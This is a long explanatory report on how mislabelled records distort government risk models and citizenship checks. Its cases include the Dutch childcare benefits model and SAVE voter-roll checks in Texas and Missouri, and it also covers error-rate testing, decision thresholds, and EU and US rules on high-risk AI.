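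A model trained on those labels will rate northern claims as three times as risky as southern ones. If the agency divides its next 400 checks in that proportion, it will again find 30 errors in the north and 10 in the south, and the false gap will persist indefinitely. If it made all 400 checks in the north, it would find 40 errors there and none in the south.

Training only on the checked claims removes this distortion, because investigators found errors in a tenth of them in both districts. It does not help if the investigators' findings are wrong. If investigators treat an unanswered letter as proof of an error, a district with unreliable post will seem to have more bad claims, no matter how the agency chooses which claims to check.

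### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch tax authority trained a risk model on its own staff's findings for more than six years. Its benefits department had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back large sums of childcare benefit. A parliamentary inquiry called this an "unprecedented injustice" in 2020, and the government resigned, according to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies.

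From April 2013 to November 2019, the department ran the model every month on new and changed claims for childcare and rent benefits. The model gave each claim a score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of claims scored below 0.2. Staff reviewed the claims with the highest scores and made the decisions without knowing the score or the reason for it. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, described the system in a letter to parliament in November 2021.

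The training examples came from claims that staff had already judged correct or incorrect. In a second letter in December, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021) disclosed that the first examples included cases from the forerunner of the department's register of suspected fraud. Later examples came from claims the model itself had selected and from others the department had picked at random. Reviews of people on a watch list also became examples. Every new claim or change made by a person on that list went to manual review, and the minister could not explain why some people in the fraud register were on the list and others were not.

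The word "incorrect" covered many different situations. Until late 2019, reviewers applied the rules strictly and could reject a whole claim because a document was missing or a parent had not paid a small part of the childcare bill. The department also lost documents that parents had sent in, and then wrongly cut their benefits.

The department's *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* gives an idea of how many labels this could have affected. It counts 26,054 selections of childcare claims for review from 2014 to 2019. Staff stopped the benefit in 39 per cent of them, reduced it in 24 per cent, left it unchanged in 30 per cent and raised it in 7 per cent. They had asked for evidence in 18,306 cases and received none in 7,946. They had sent a request but no reminder in about two-thirds of the 10,181 cases in which they stopped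 the benefit. Some "incorrect" labels therefore probably recorded an unanswered letter. The figures do not show how many of those parents were entitled to the money.

#### How nationality entered the model

When staff built the model, they included an indicator for whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applicants with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. A gang had recently committed large-scale benefit fraud using people brought from Bulgaria, and staff also believed that foreign applicants made more mistakes on their forms.

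The Dutch data protection authority's July 2020 investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, reproduces part of the model's scorecard from May 2018. Nationality code 1, presumably "not Dutch", added 8 points, and code 0 subtracted 1. A missing or unknown nationality also added 8 points, so a Dutch parent with a blank in that field would have received the same points for nationality as a foreigner. The number of parents affected is unknown.

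The authority found that the indicator was unlawful because the department did not need it. Many foreigners are entitled to childcare benefit, including EU citizens registered with a Dutch municipality and other foreigners with a valid residence permit. An indicator that combined nationality with registration and residence status would have predicted entitlement better and relied less on nationality. The authority also found that the indicator discriminated on the basis of nationality, but did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. Its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for unlawfully processing personal data.

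Amnesty International argues that the model's self-learning mechanism reproduced discriminatory flaws in its design. But according to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën, the nationality indicator's weight fell over the years as the model received more examples of correct claims from foreigners, so the new examples seem to have weakened this bias. The department dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

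Other indicators could still stand in for nationality. One was the age of a person's citizen service number, which the department used to tell how long someone had been in the country. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the department's review of whom the model selected, found that the median age of these numbers was 2 years among selected childcare applicants and 28 years among all recipients. It also found that 21 per cent of the selected childcare applicants were not Dutch, compared with 4 per cent of all recipients. For rent benefit, the shares were 31 and 7 per cent.

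The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights looked at descent instead of nationality. Equinet reports that the odds of selection for people of foreign descent were 8.39 times those for people of Dutch descent in 2014, and 5.74 times in 2018. These raw comparisons do not account for income. People on low incomes receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments, which explains part of the gap. The department says it cannot isolate the effect of any single indicator, because the indicators and their weights kept changing and each affected the others.

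#### How much of the harm came from the model

The department's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024) reports that the model selected claims from about 80,000 people, roughly 5,500 of whom were also recognised victims of the scandal. The number of people compensated later reached 44,000. The 5,500 and 44,000 figures come from different dates, but they suggest that most victims came to the department's attention in some other way. The overlap also does not prove that the model caused the harm to those 5,500, since many of them may also have faced other checks.

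Another route was investigations into childcare providers suspected of organising fraud, which led staff to review the parents who used them. The minister told parliament in December 2021 that these investigations did not use the model. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) corrected this four months later, saying that a screening team that helped to start such investigations had received the risk scores. The scores had also helped to select addresses for joint inspections with other agencies. PwC found in 2023 that this sharing with other agencies had not directly led to cuts in benefits.

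The department's 2024 study examined whether reviewers had been harsher with people the model selected. Staff compared 1,200 of these people's files with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign of harsher treatment. Two outside professors validated the design and results. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable, so the childcare files are the better evidence. In those files, reviewers marked 233 of the 600 people the model had selected, and 186 of the 600 in the comparison group, for manual review of all later changes.

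This result supports the model less than it appears to, because the other checks applied the same strict rules and the study did not test whether the model had selected the right people. A parent who lost a benefit over one missing document may have been treated no worse than others under review, but might never have been reviewed without a high score from the model.

The label "victim" is also uncertain. Sources told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people compensated were not really victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Many had qualified by saying they never received a letter about the end of their benefit, and the government chose to believe them even when its own records showed that letters were sent. The ministry said it could not give a reliable number without reassessing every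 file. Anyone who used the list of victims to measure the model's errors would again be testing against noisy labels.

### Finding and reducing wrong labels

#### Correcting for known error rates

Training adjusts a model to minimise its loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the labels. A noise-corrected loss uses the rates a and b from the formula above so that the model estimates the true risk instead of the recorded one. This works if the rates are accurate and apply to everyone.

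When a class is rare, even a small mistake in the rates matters. If an analyst set *a* to 19 per cent instead of 20 in the first example, the corrected risk would be 2.2 per cent, more than double the true risk. At 20.8 per cent, it would be zero. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, notes that most such corrections assume label noise is unrelated to people's features, and that a statistical test on one widely used set of clothing images rejected this assumption. Methods that pick out the examples with trustworthy labels do not need the assumption, but they can also perform much worse on realistic noise.

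#### Looking for labels that disagree with the model

Confident learning is a popular method for finding individual wrong labels. The analyst trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict the rest, so that no example influences its own prediction. The threshold for each class is the average probability the model assigns to that class among the examples labeled with it. An example is suspect if its probability for the class it is labeled with is below that class's threshold and its probability for another class is above that other class's threshold.

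The method works badly on the retired and working voters. The threshold is about 80 per cent for "citizen" and about 25 per cent for "noncitizen". The model gives every retired voter a 30 per cent chance of being a noncitizen, which is above the "noncitizen" threshold, so the method accepts all 150 of their stale labels and flags the 350 correct ones as likely errors. Among working voters, it flags all 58 "noncitizen" labels, including 48 that are wrong and 10 that belong to the only real noncitizens in the data.

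The method fails here because it assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. It does better when wrong labels are scattered among otherwise similar people and when the model has evidence independent of the faulty record.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) drop that assumption in *Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise*. Their algorithm corrects the labels that conflict with the model's most confident predictions, retrains the model, and repeats. They prove that it approaches the best possible classifier for a wide family of noise patterns. The proof requires labels to be more reliable in clearer cases, which again does not hold for long-naturalised pensioners.

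A model that trains for long enough can memorise its wrong labels. It then predicts them confidently, so checks that look for disagreement between predictions and labels miss them. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) proposes a check for this. For each example, it measures how the recorded label and the closest alternative would each change the model, and compares the result with the typical pattern for each class. The check takes 14 to 27 seconds for 5,000 examples. The owner of the data has to share only a few numbers per example, which could suit agencies that are not allowed to exchange records. But if 95 per cent of the "noncitizen" labels are wrong, the typical pattern for that class will mostly describe citizens with outdated records, so the method would probably struggle with the 1,000 voters too.

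Removing examples with suspect labels does not necessarily improve a model. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) applies three detection methods to 870,514 phone apps. All three flagged the same 7,598 apps as suspect, less than 1 per cent of the data, and neither deleting those apps nor reversing their labels improved the model. Deleting a larger group of suspects, about a third of the apps, made the model worse because it also removed useful examples. However, the test labels were as noisy as the training labels, so a real improvement might not have been visible.

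#### Using a model to find errors in the records

An agency can use the same techniques to clean its files. It would train a model to predict the citizenship code from other information, then have clerks look up the people whose code differs from the prediction. A noncitizen code in the file of someone with a US passport would be an obvious one to check, though a simple rule could find it without a model. The Census Bureau already clears many outdated entries by comparing files directly.

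The agency should treat such a disagreement as a reason to look for a document. If it let the model overwrite the codes, the 10 noncitizens in the example would be recorded as citizens and 350 retired citizens as noncitizens. Having a clerk check first takes some staff time, but it also shows the agency how often the model is right.

#### Checking a random sample

The most dependable remedy is to check a random sample of the labels against documents. If an agency checked 50 of the 208 "noncitizen" labels this way, it would expect to find that about 48 belonged to citizens. From that result, it could conclude that between 86 and 99 per cent of all 208 were wrong. To correct the model's ranking as well, it would need separate samples of retired and working voters.

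Checking records is expensive, and checkers make mistakes. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) describes a method for dealing with both problems. Every case gets an automated score. Two people also label a random sample of cases, and an adjudicator decides a random part of that sample. Because the analyst knows each case's chance of selection, the adjudicated cases can be used to correct the human labels, which can then be used to correct the automated scores. The method is designed to estimate statistical relationships in a population, so it would be more useful for measuring how the rate of stale records varies with age than for determining one voter's status.

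All of this depends on the adjudicator being right. A person who became a citizen through a parent may have no certificate, and an adjudicator who requires one will confirm the wrong label. The Dutch department's training examples already included some randomly selected claims. Random selection could correct for the model's choice of whom to investigate, but not for the reviewers' strictness, because the same reviewers judged those claims too.

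### Language models that learn from records and language models that read them

An agency can use a language model with its records in two ways. It can train the model further on old files, such as thousands of past cases and officials' decisions in them. Or it can leave the model unchanged and include one person's file in the request each time a caseworker asks a question.

Errors in the files used to train a language model affect it in the same way they affect a scoring model. If officials often rejected applicants whose records were out of date, the language model may learn to recommend rejecting similar applicants, and its fluent explanation may hide where the recommendation came from. Correcting a person's record after training does not change what the model learned from it, and removing that influence is a separate and harder task.

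A model that only reads the file, without being trained on it, can use the correct code as soon as a clerk enters it. The model can still misread the file, or fill a gap with an assumption from its original training, such as guessing that someone with a foreign name and a blank citizenship field is a noncitizen. Caseworkers can catch such mistakes if the answer cites the entry it relies on.

The errors in training records can also come from another model. If caseworkers save a model's summaries and the agency later trains a new model on them, each misreading becomes a label. An agency might also ask a language model to sort a million old files into "citizen" and "noncitizen" because hiring people to do it would cost too much. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* lists the output of language models among the newer sources of label noise. The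 agency can limit the damage by recording which labels came from a model and having people check a random sample of them before training.

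## Testing a system before it is used on people

Before an agency uses a citizenship check, it needs to measure how often the check is wrong by testing it on people whose status it knows from another source. Comparing the results with the records the check uses will not reveal this, because a result based on an outdated record will match that record. According to MALDEF, Leland Dudek, who was acting head of the Social Security Administration as recently as May 2025, has said on the record that its data are "not a reliable way to determine citizenship".

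### Testing the task the system will perform

A system's accuracy at one task is weak evidence of its accuracy at another. The US housing department cited an accuracy statistic for SAVE in its analysis of a proposed rule. The privacy group EPIC (2026) objected that the figure was unrelated to how well SAVE verifies US citizenship.

Testers should also submit records the same way offices do in real cases. DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2026), an internal review of SAVE, explains that SAVE does not prompt offices that upload a list to start additional verification, and that this step would require an immigration number anyway. If testers look up naturalised citizens one at a time by immigration number, they will learn little about what happens when a county uploads the last four digits of its voters' Social Security numbers.

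DHS lists six phases of expansion for SAVE, including connections to passport data and driving licence numbers. Each new connection can change which record the system finds, so an earlier test may no longer be valid. The Campaign Legal Center (2025) complained in a comment on the expansion that DHS had not publicly shown that it had matched the existing datasets properly.

### Building a test set from independent proof

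A county that registers voters at naturalisation ceremonies has a list of people who are certainly citizens. It can test directly for stale records by running those people through the check a few months later. Few of them will have updated their Social Security files by then, so the test may overstate the error rate for naturalised citizens in general. It may also understate the rate for people who naturalised decades ago, whose immigration files are less likely to be electronic. A list taken from the immigration database would be a poor test of SAVE, which searches that database, because the list would omit anyone whose naturalisation was not recorded there.

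Passport files include citizens by birth, people who naturalised long ago and many who became citizens through a parent. They leave out citizens who have never had a passport, and these citizens are poorer on average. If the check can search passport records, it will also be more accurate for passport holders than for everyone else.

The most representative method is to draw a random sample from the voter roll and inspect each person's certificate by hand. However, some people will not reply, and those who do are more likely to have their papers in order and a current address on file. Suppose 60 per cent reply and the check wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them, but would wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of the rest. The true rate is then 0.26 per cent, more than twice the measured rate. The agency can reduce this bias by searching its own files for proof first, then visiting a random sample of the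 people who did not reply. It should also promise that nobody will lose anything by not taking part.

The agency also needs to test the check on known noncitizens, such as people who have just renewed a green card, to find out how many noncitizens it misses. They are an imperfect substitute for the few noncitizens on a voter roll, some of whom may be there because a file wrongly lists them as citizens.

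### How many people to test

A test that finds no errors still leaves some doubt about the true error rate. If a check wrongly flags a share p of citizens, the chance that it flags none of n randomly chosen citizens is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If a test of n cases finds no errors, the agency can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995).

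If a test of 300 cases produces no false positives, the upper limit on the false positive rate is 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 0.01 per cent, roughly the estimate for SAVE, takes 30,000 cases with no false positives. The number of cases needed rises quickly if the test produces any.

| Wrong flags found | Upper limit on the rate | Citizens needed to show a rate below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
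| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 78,000 |

The agency should choose the number of test cases in advance, because adding people until the result looks good makes the 95 per cent figure meaningless. It should also allow for the possibility that an acceptable check fails by chance. A check with a true error rate of 0.005 per cent, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error.

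When error rates are this low, mistakes in the test set matter as well. If one person in 10,000 on the list of "citizens" is not a citizen, a perfect check will flag that person and appear to have a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent. A clerk should therefore re-examine every apparent error, which takes little time because there are so few.

These numbers apply separately to each group of interest. Naturalised citizens are about a tenth of eligible American voters, so a random sample of 30,000 will include about 3,000 of them. If the check flags none of those 3,000, the agency has shown only that their rate of wrong flags is below 0.1 per cent. To show that it is below 0.01 per cent, the agency would need to test 30,000 naturalised citizens. Many counties have fewer than that, so several counties or a whole state would have to run the test together. A serious problem is easier to find,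 because if the true rate is one in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 naturalised citizens has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong flag.

The upper limit is a poor basis for planning. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using it in later calculations to be cautious may backfire. For example, after 3,000 clean cases an agency might take the upper limit of 0.1 per cent as its false positive rate and predict 10,000 wrong flags among 10 million voters. It might then reject the check and demand documents from everybody, which would burden far more citizens. Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the test result with what is already known. If experience with similar checks is equivalent to having seen about one error in 10,000 cases, adding 30,000 clean cases gives an estimate of one in 40,000.

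### Checking people the system did not flag

Because false positives occur only among the people flagged, an agency can estimate the false positive rate with less work by running the check on a real voter roll, taking no action against anyone, and investigating every flag. Suppose it flags 500 of 1,000,000 voters, and clerks find that 400 are noncitizens and 100 are citizens. A fifth of the flags are wrong, and the false positive rate is about 0.01 per cent. This method works only if the clerks can determine citizenship in nearly every flagged case.

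The trial does not measure how many noncitizens the check missed. Even if the agency examines 3,000 of the 999,500 unflagged voters and finds no noncitizens, there could be up to about 1,000 among the unflagged voters. The check could therefore have caught anywhere from 29 per cent (400 of 1,400) to all of the noncitizens on the roll.

Sampling the voters most likely to include missed noncitizens gives a much better estimate of how many the check missed. Suppose 50,000 of the unflagged voters were born abroad. If all 3,000 voters sampled from this group prove to be citizens, at most about 50 noncitizens remain in it, and the check caught at least 89 per cent of noncitizens. This assumes that the files list hardly any noncitizens as born in the United States, which a smaller sample of voters listed that way could test.

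### Setting a threshold from the costs of mistakes

When a system produces a score, someone has to decide how high it must be to trigger a flag. Let F be the loss caused by flagging an eligible person and M the loss avoided by flagging an ineligible one. If p is the probability that the person is ineligible, a flag is worthwhile when pM > (1 − p)F, that is, when p > F/(F + M).

Suppose a benefits office sends a letter to everyone it flags. Each letter to an eligible claimant costs $80 in staff and claimant time. The claimant also has a 5 per cent chance of missing the deadline and losing $4,000, which adds an expected $200, so F is $280. Stopping payments to an ineligible claimant saves $2,520 after staff costs. The threshold is therefore 280/(280 + 2,520), or 10 per cent.

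Before setting the threshold, the office checked a random sample of claims at each score level and estimated how many claimants were ineligible. The table's last two columns show the net benefit of flagging everyone at each level, first with the 5 per cent risk of missing the deadline and then with a 25 per cent risk.

| Score | Claims | Ineligible | Net benefit at 5% risk | Net benefit at 25% risk |
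|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 60 (60%) | $140,000 | $108,000 |
| Medium | 400 | 60 (15%) | $56,000 | −$216,000 |
| Low | 2,000 | 60 (3%) | −$392,000 | −$1,944,000 |

If 5 per cent of eligible claimants would miss the deadline, the office should flag the high and medium scores. If a quarter would miss it, F rises to $1,080 and the threshold to 30 per cent, so only the high scores are worth flagging. Clearer letters and longer deadlines would therefore let the office investigate more claims without doing more harm than good.

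The probabilities must come from checked cases. The model trained on stale records put foreign-born voters' risk at 20.8 per cent instead of 1 per cent. An agency with a threshold of 10 per cent would flag all of these voters if it trusted the model, but none if it knew the true risk.

Officials can compare the harm of leaving a noncitizen registered with the harm of removing a citizen. Suppose they consider one unlawful vote as bad as one lawful vote prevented. Of the 6,600 noncitizens New Jersey registered by mistake, about 6 per cent had voted. At that rate, if half of wrongly removed citizens would have voted, cancelling a registration does more good than harm only when the person is at least 89 per cent likely to be a noncitizen (0.5/0.56). The best estimate of that likelihood for people flagged by SAVE is at most 78 per cent. Noncitizens who register knowingly are probably more likely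 to vote than those in New Jersey, and if half of them did, the threshold would fall to 50 per cent.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires testing of "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits and examining applications for asylum, visas and residence permits. The list does not expressly include checks on voter rolls.

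Article 10 requires the data used to train and test such a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. If developers build a system without training a model, these duties cover only the test data. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must state in the instructions. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most high-risk systems. They must describe who will be affected, what harm could result, how people will oversee the system and what they will do if something goes wrong.

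Article 10 does not cover an outdated record that the system consults when deciding a case, because the record is neither training nor test data. Article 26 separately requires the body using the system to ensure that the data it enters are relevant and representative, as far as it controls them.

An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. It also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. This should make it easier to test error rates by group. A developer who concludes that a system on the list is not high-risk must still register it, the law firm Freshfields notes. The European Commission's guidelines on making that judgement were still in draft in July 2026, according to the law firm Paul,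 Weiss.

### What US federal rules require

American federal agencies must follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to government services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for deciding benefit claims or detecting fraud in government services.

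Before using such a system, an agency must run tests that reflect the results it expects in real use. If it cannot see the code or data, it can submit cases and observe the answers. It must also write an impact assessment that covers the quality of the data and whether they suit the purpose. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Like the AI Act, the memorandum sets no minimum sample size or maximum error rate, so a test on 200 people could formally satisfy it.

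Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. Small, short pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The rules do not bind state governments, so they do not cover a model that a state builds to screen voters.

M-25-21 was still in force in August 2026, when the federal personnel office issued advice on using AI in hiring. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the office advised that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the result. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that a tool can strongly influence a decision and still escape the testing rules. The personnel office has a point when the official examines the evidence, but a caseworker who reads only a model's summary of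 an immigration file has not examined it.

DHS has already used this test to reclassify some of its tools. In July 2026 it decided that an AI tool for searching visa applicants' data was not high-impact because the tool only provided an advanced search, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. DHS gave no reason for reclassifying an identity app for travellers, and it deleted the risk information it had published about the app.

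### When a database lookup counts as AI

A program that looks up a Social Security number and returns the stored citizenship code follows fixed rules written by people. OMB excludes systems whose behaviour is defined only by such rules from its definition of AI. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) likewise exclude database software that sorts or filters records by set criteria. A plain lookup therefore falls outside both sets of testing rules, even if it returns many outdated codes.

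It is less clear whether software that matches names counts as an AI system. The European guidelines include "matching" among the operations that rule-based AI systems can use to reason from knowledge encoded by experts. Software that uses a table of equivalent Bengali surnames might qualify, but software that only looks for exact matches probably would not. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

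A linking program that learns its weights from data is AI under the American memorandum, which states that no system is too simple to count. Its status in Europe is less certain. The European guidelines exclude some simple prediction methods, and a passage on optimisation treats long-established use as a sign of basic data processing, so programs that use the Fellegi-Sunter method might be exempt.

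*Growing Use of Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Immigration Adjudications*, by the law firm Cozen O'Connor, describes a machine-learning model that matches names, birth dates and identifying numbers for SAVE and E-Verify. If that is correct, the matching step is AI under M-25-21. DHS would have to test it as high-impact only if its output were a principal basis for a decision. The department could argue that the model just finds a record and that a state or local office decides what to do about it.

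## Acting on a flag: review, notice and burden of proof

After flagging someone, an agency must decide whether to search other files for evidence or write to the person at once. It must also decide how long to allow for a reply, such as one month or three, whether the person can keep voting or working in the meantime, and what to conclude if no reply comes. Texas and Missouri chose differently after checking voters in SAVE, and their choices caused trouble for citizens in both states.

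### Searching other files before writing

In October 2025 the Texas secretary of state sent counties the names of the 2,724 flagged voters and told the counties to treat SAVE's results as "weak matches", according to The Texas Tribune. A county has to investigate a weak match before removing the voter, but it removes a voter without further investigation or notice after a strong match, such as a confirmed death record.

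The state did not specify what an investigation had to include. A county officials' association told NPR that most counties relied on mailed letters, which few people answered. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune found that some counties waited for clearer instructions, while others wrote to voters but did not remove those who failed to reply. Two citizens with identical records could therefore be treated differently depending on where they lived. LULAC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Declaratory Relief* (2026), filed by Latino civil rights groups and Common Cause, argues that federal law forbids this.

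Some counties found proof of citizenship in the state's driving licence files. Potter County quickly confirmed that three of its nine flagged voters had citizenship documents there. In Travis County, about a quarter of the 97 flagged voters had registered through the licence office, but the state's search found proof for only 11 of the 97. Registration through that office is a good reason to check a voter's licence file for proof, but the file may not contain any.

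Votebeat's *Texas is cross-referencing its list of potential noncitizen voters with driver's license* (2026) gives the state's reasons for not searching the driver's licence files first. The licence department uses SAVE, so officials expected the two sources to agree. Its staff also have to check each record by hand, and the counties were short of time. Federal law restricts systematic removals in the 90 days before a federal election, so the period for making them before the 3 March 2026 primary ended in early December.

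Time was a real constraint. When the state requested a full search on 4 May 2026, the department took until 16 June. A search of that length starting on 20 October would have ended around 2 December, just as the window was closing. But the state could have searched first and written to the remaining voters after the primary, although this would have left some noncitizens on the roll for another election. Contreras (2026) reports in *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting* that by September 2026 the state had confirmed that 578 of the 2,724 were citizens and had referred 117 cases of possible noncitizen voting for investigation.

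An earlier dispute in Texas led to a simple safeguard. In 2019 the state announced that it had found 95,000 possible noncitizens on its voter roll, but many had naturalised since showing their immigration papers at a licence office. A federal judge temporarily halted the removals (The Texas Tribune, *Federal judge temporarily blocks Texas from purging voters in citizenship review*, 2019), and the state later settled.

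Under the procedure that followed, Texas looks for people who registered before they showed a document indicating that they were not citizens. A woman who registered in 2022 and showed a valid green card in 2023 was almost certainly not a citizen when she registered. If she had instead shown the card in 2012, she might have naturalised before registering. Any agency with dated evidence of noncitizenship can apply this test without writing to anyone.

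### Proof of citizenship and the time to find it

Sending a letter takes the agency little effort because the voter has to find and submit the proof of citizenship. The Texas notices asked for proof such as a passport, birth certificate or naturalisation certificate within 30 days. A survey cited by NPR found that 7 per cent of adult citizens in Texas, and 12 per cent of those under 30, lack easy access to such documents. A related national survey in 2023 found that about 9 per cent of adult citizens, or 21 million people, lack easy access to them.

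These averages probably understate the difficulty for flagged voters, most of whom were born abroad. Nel, the Texas voter who became a citizen through his parents, would have needed his South African birth certificate and a parent's naturalisation certificate if he had not had a passport. A replacement naturalisation certificate costs about $500 and can take months. A routine passport application took four to six weeks in 2025, so a citizen who applied on the day the letter arrived could still have missed the deadline.

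Missouri planned to give flagged voters 90 days to respond. The Missouri Secretary of State's *Confirmation Notice* acknowledges that the databases may be out of date and lets voters return a signed affirmation of citizenship instead of documents. An affirmation is weak protection against someone prepared to lie, but it should catch people who registered by mistake and now understand the question. It also lets citizens without documents stay on the roll. A bill summarised by the Missouri House of Representatives would give voters 30 days and require proof of citizenship.

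Longer reply periods work only if the state starts early. A state that allows 90 days for replies and must finish removals 90 days before an election has to mail its letters 180 days ahead, or by early May for a November election. If it also wants six weeks to search its own files, it has to start in late March. Kansas now requires one of its two yearly SAVE checks to be complete at least 180 days before a federal general election, according to the ACLU of Kansas (2026).

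A state that starts late may have to leave flagged voters on the roll until after the election. The Associated Press article *Supreme Court lets Trump use revamped voter eligibility database* (2026) therefore said the September 2026 order restoring SAVE was likely to have little effect on that November's election.

### What silence means

Texas law requires officials to cancel a registration if the voter does not respond to a letter within 30 days, or if the letter comes back with no forwarding address. NPR reported in December 2025 that 14 of the 84 flagged voters in Denton County had proved their citizenship. Another 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not citizens. The county cancelled the other 56 registrations after getting no reply, including five where the letter came back.

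One of the 56 was Nel, a citizen. Nobody had established whether the other 55 were citizens, so anywhere from 18 to 83 per cent of the county's flags could have been wrong. The county's election administrator, Frank Phillips, told ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that his gut feeling was that most of the flagged voters were citizens. He had removed them to comply with the state's instructions.

A flagged voter's failure to reply is stronger evidence of noncitizenship when more citizens normally reply. Suppose 220 of 1,000 flagged voters are citizens, in line with the Bipartisan Policy Center's estimate of wrong flags, and no noncitizens reply.

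| Citizens who send proof | Citizens who stay silent | Noncitizens who stay silent | Noncitizens among the silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 176 | 780 | 82% |
| 60% | 88 | 780 | 90% |
| 90% | 22 | 780 | 97% |

The earlier comparison of unlawful and lost votes set the threshold for cancelling a registration at an 89 per cent probability that the voter is not a citizen. A voter's failure to reply is just enough to meet that threshold if 60 per cent of citizens reply, but not if 20 per cent do. An office can raise the reply rate with a second letter, a text message or a phone call. It can also trace a random sample of the voters who did not reply to estimate how many are citizens.

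A returned envelope is even weaker evidence about citizenship, because it mainly suggests that the voter has moved. Federal law has a separate and much slower procedure for voters who may have moved. The county officials' association told NPR that more than half of the flagged Texans appeared to be inactive voters who had never voted, so many letters may have gone to old addresses. Cancelling those registrations would also have prevented fewer lawful votes than assumed in the threshold.

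### Voting while the check continues

In November 2025 Missouri's secretary of state sent clerks lists of flagged voters and said his office would verify the results. In the meantime, clerks were to change the voters' status so that they could not vote. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune counted more than 1,200 flagged voters in seven of the state's ten most populous counties.

One argument for suspending people before review is that officials cannot remove an unlawful vote from the count afterwards, because ballots are secret. But a citizen turned away on election day also loses that vote permanently, and Missouri was acting on results it had not yet checked.

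In January 2026 the state sent shorter lists and told clerks to restore the voters it had flagged in error. The list for St Louis County fell from 691 names to 133, and Boone County's from 74 to 33. The separate election board for the city of St Louis had followed its attorney's advice and left its flagged voters' status unchanged. The secretary of state's office said the law allowed status changes during an investigation, but the provisions it cited did not directly address citizenship. When the reporters asked whether suspending voters before verifying the results was a problem, the secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said that was a "good point".

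ABC 17 News reports that county clerks had proposed alternatives, including having the state's revenue department, which issues driving licences, share people's immigration status with local election offices.

A flagged voter can also cast a provisional ballot, which officials keep apart and count only if they confirm that the person is eligible. This makes more work for the office, and the voter may have to return with proof within a few days. But it preserves a citizen's vote without counting a noncitizen's.

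### Wrongful cancellations and reinstatement

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) describes four Texas citizens whose Social Security records still listed them as noncitizens. Two kept their registrations by sending proof, and the county cancelled the other two, including Nel's. One woman did not know she had lost her registration and had to make several phone calls to find out why and how to restore it.

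Texas told the court that it never cancels a registration on a SAVE result alone, because it carries out "additional verification" first. In these cases, the verification consisted of asking citizens for proof of citizenship, and those who did not answer in time lost their registrations.

Voters who had the documents could get back on the roll fairly easily. Texas counties must restore a registration immediately when the voter shows proof, even at a polling place on election day. Nel renewed his passport, showed it to county officials and voted in the spring primary and runoff, according to Joffe-Block (2026).

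On 29 July 2026 the state told counties to reinstate people whose proof was in the licence files, without requiring anything more from them. By then the primary and runoff were over, and there was still no statewide count of the registrations counties had cancelled, according to The Texas Tribune.

Quick reinstatement makes a wrongful cancellation less harmful. If half of the wrongly removed citizens who try to vote can regain their registration at the polls, the threshold for cancelling falls from 89 to 81 per cent. But a citizen who never received the letter may arrive with only a driving licence and not have time to fetch other documents.

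Replying can also mean giving documents to more than one office. The Texas Secretary of State instructed counties to send a copy of each voter's proof to the state, which would pass it to USCIS. That could help the agency correct its records, but it may discourage voters from replying. Nel did not want to send a copy of his passport and preferred to show it in person.

### Mismatch notices at work

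E-Verify gives workers less time than the Texas notices gave voters, but it protects their jobs while they contest an error. If a new worker's details do not match Social Security and DHS records, the system returns a "tentative nonconfirmation". The employer must tell the worker privately and explain how to contest it.

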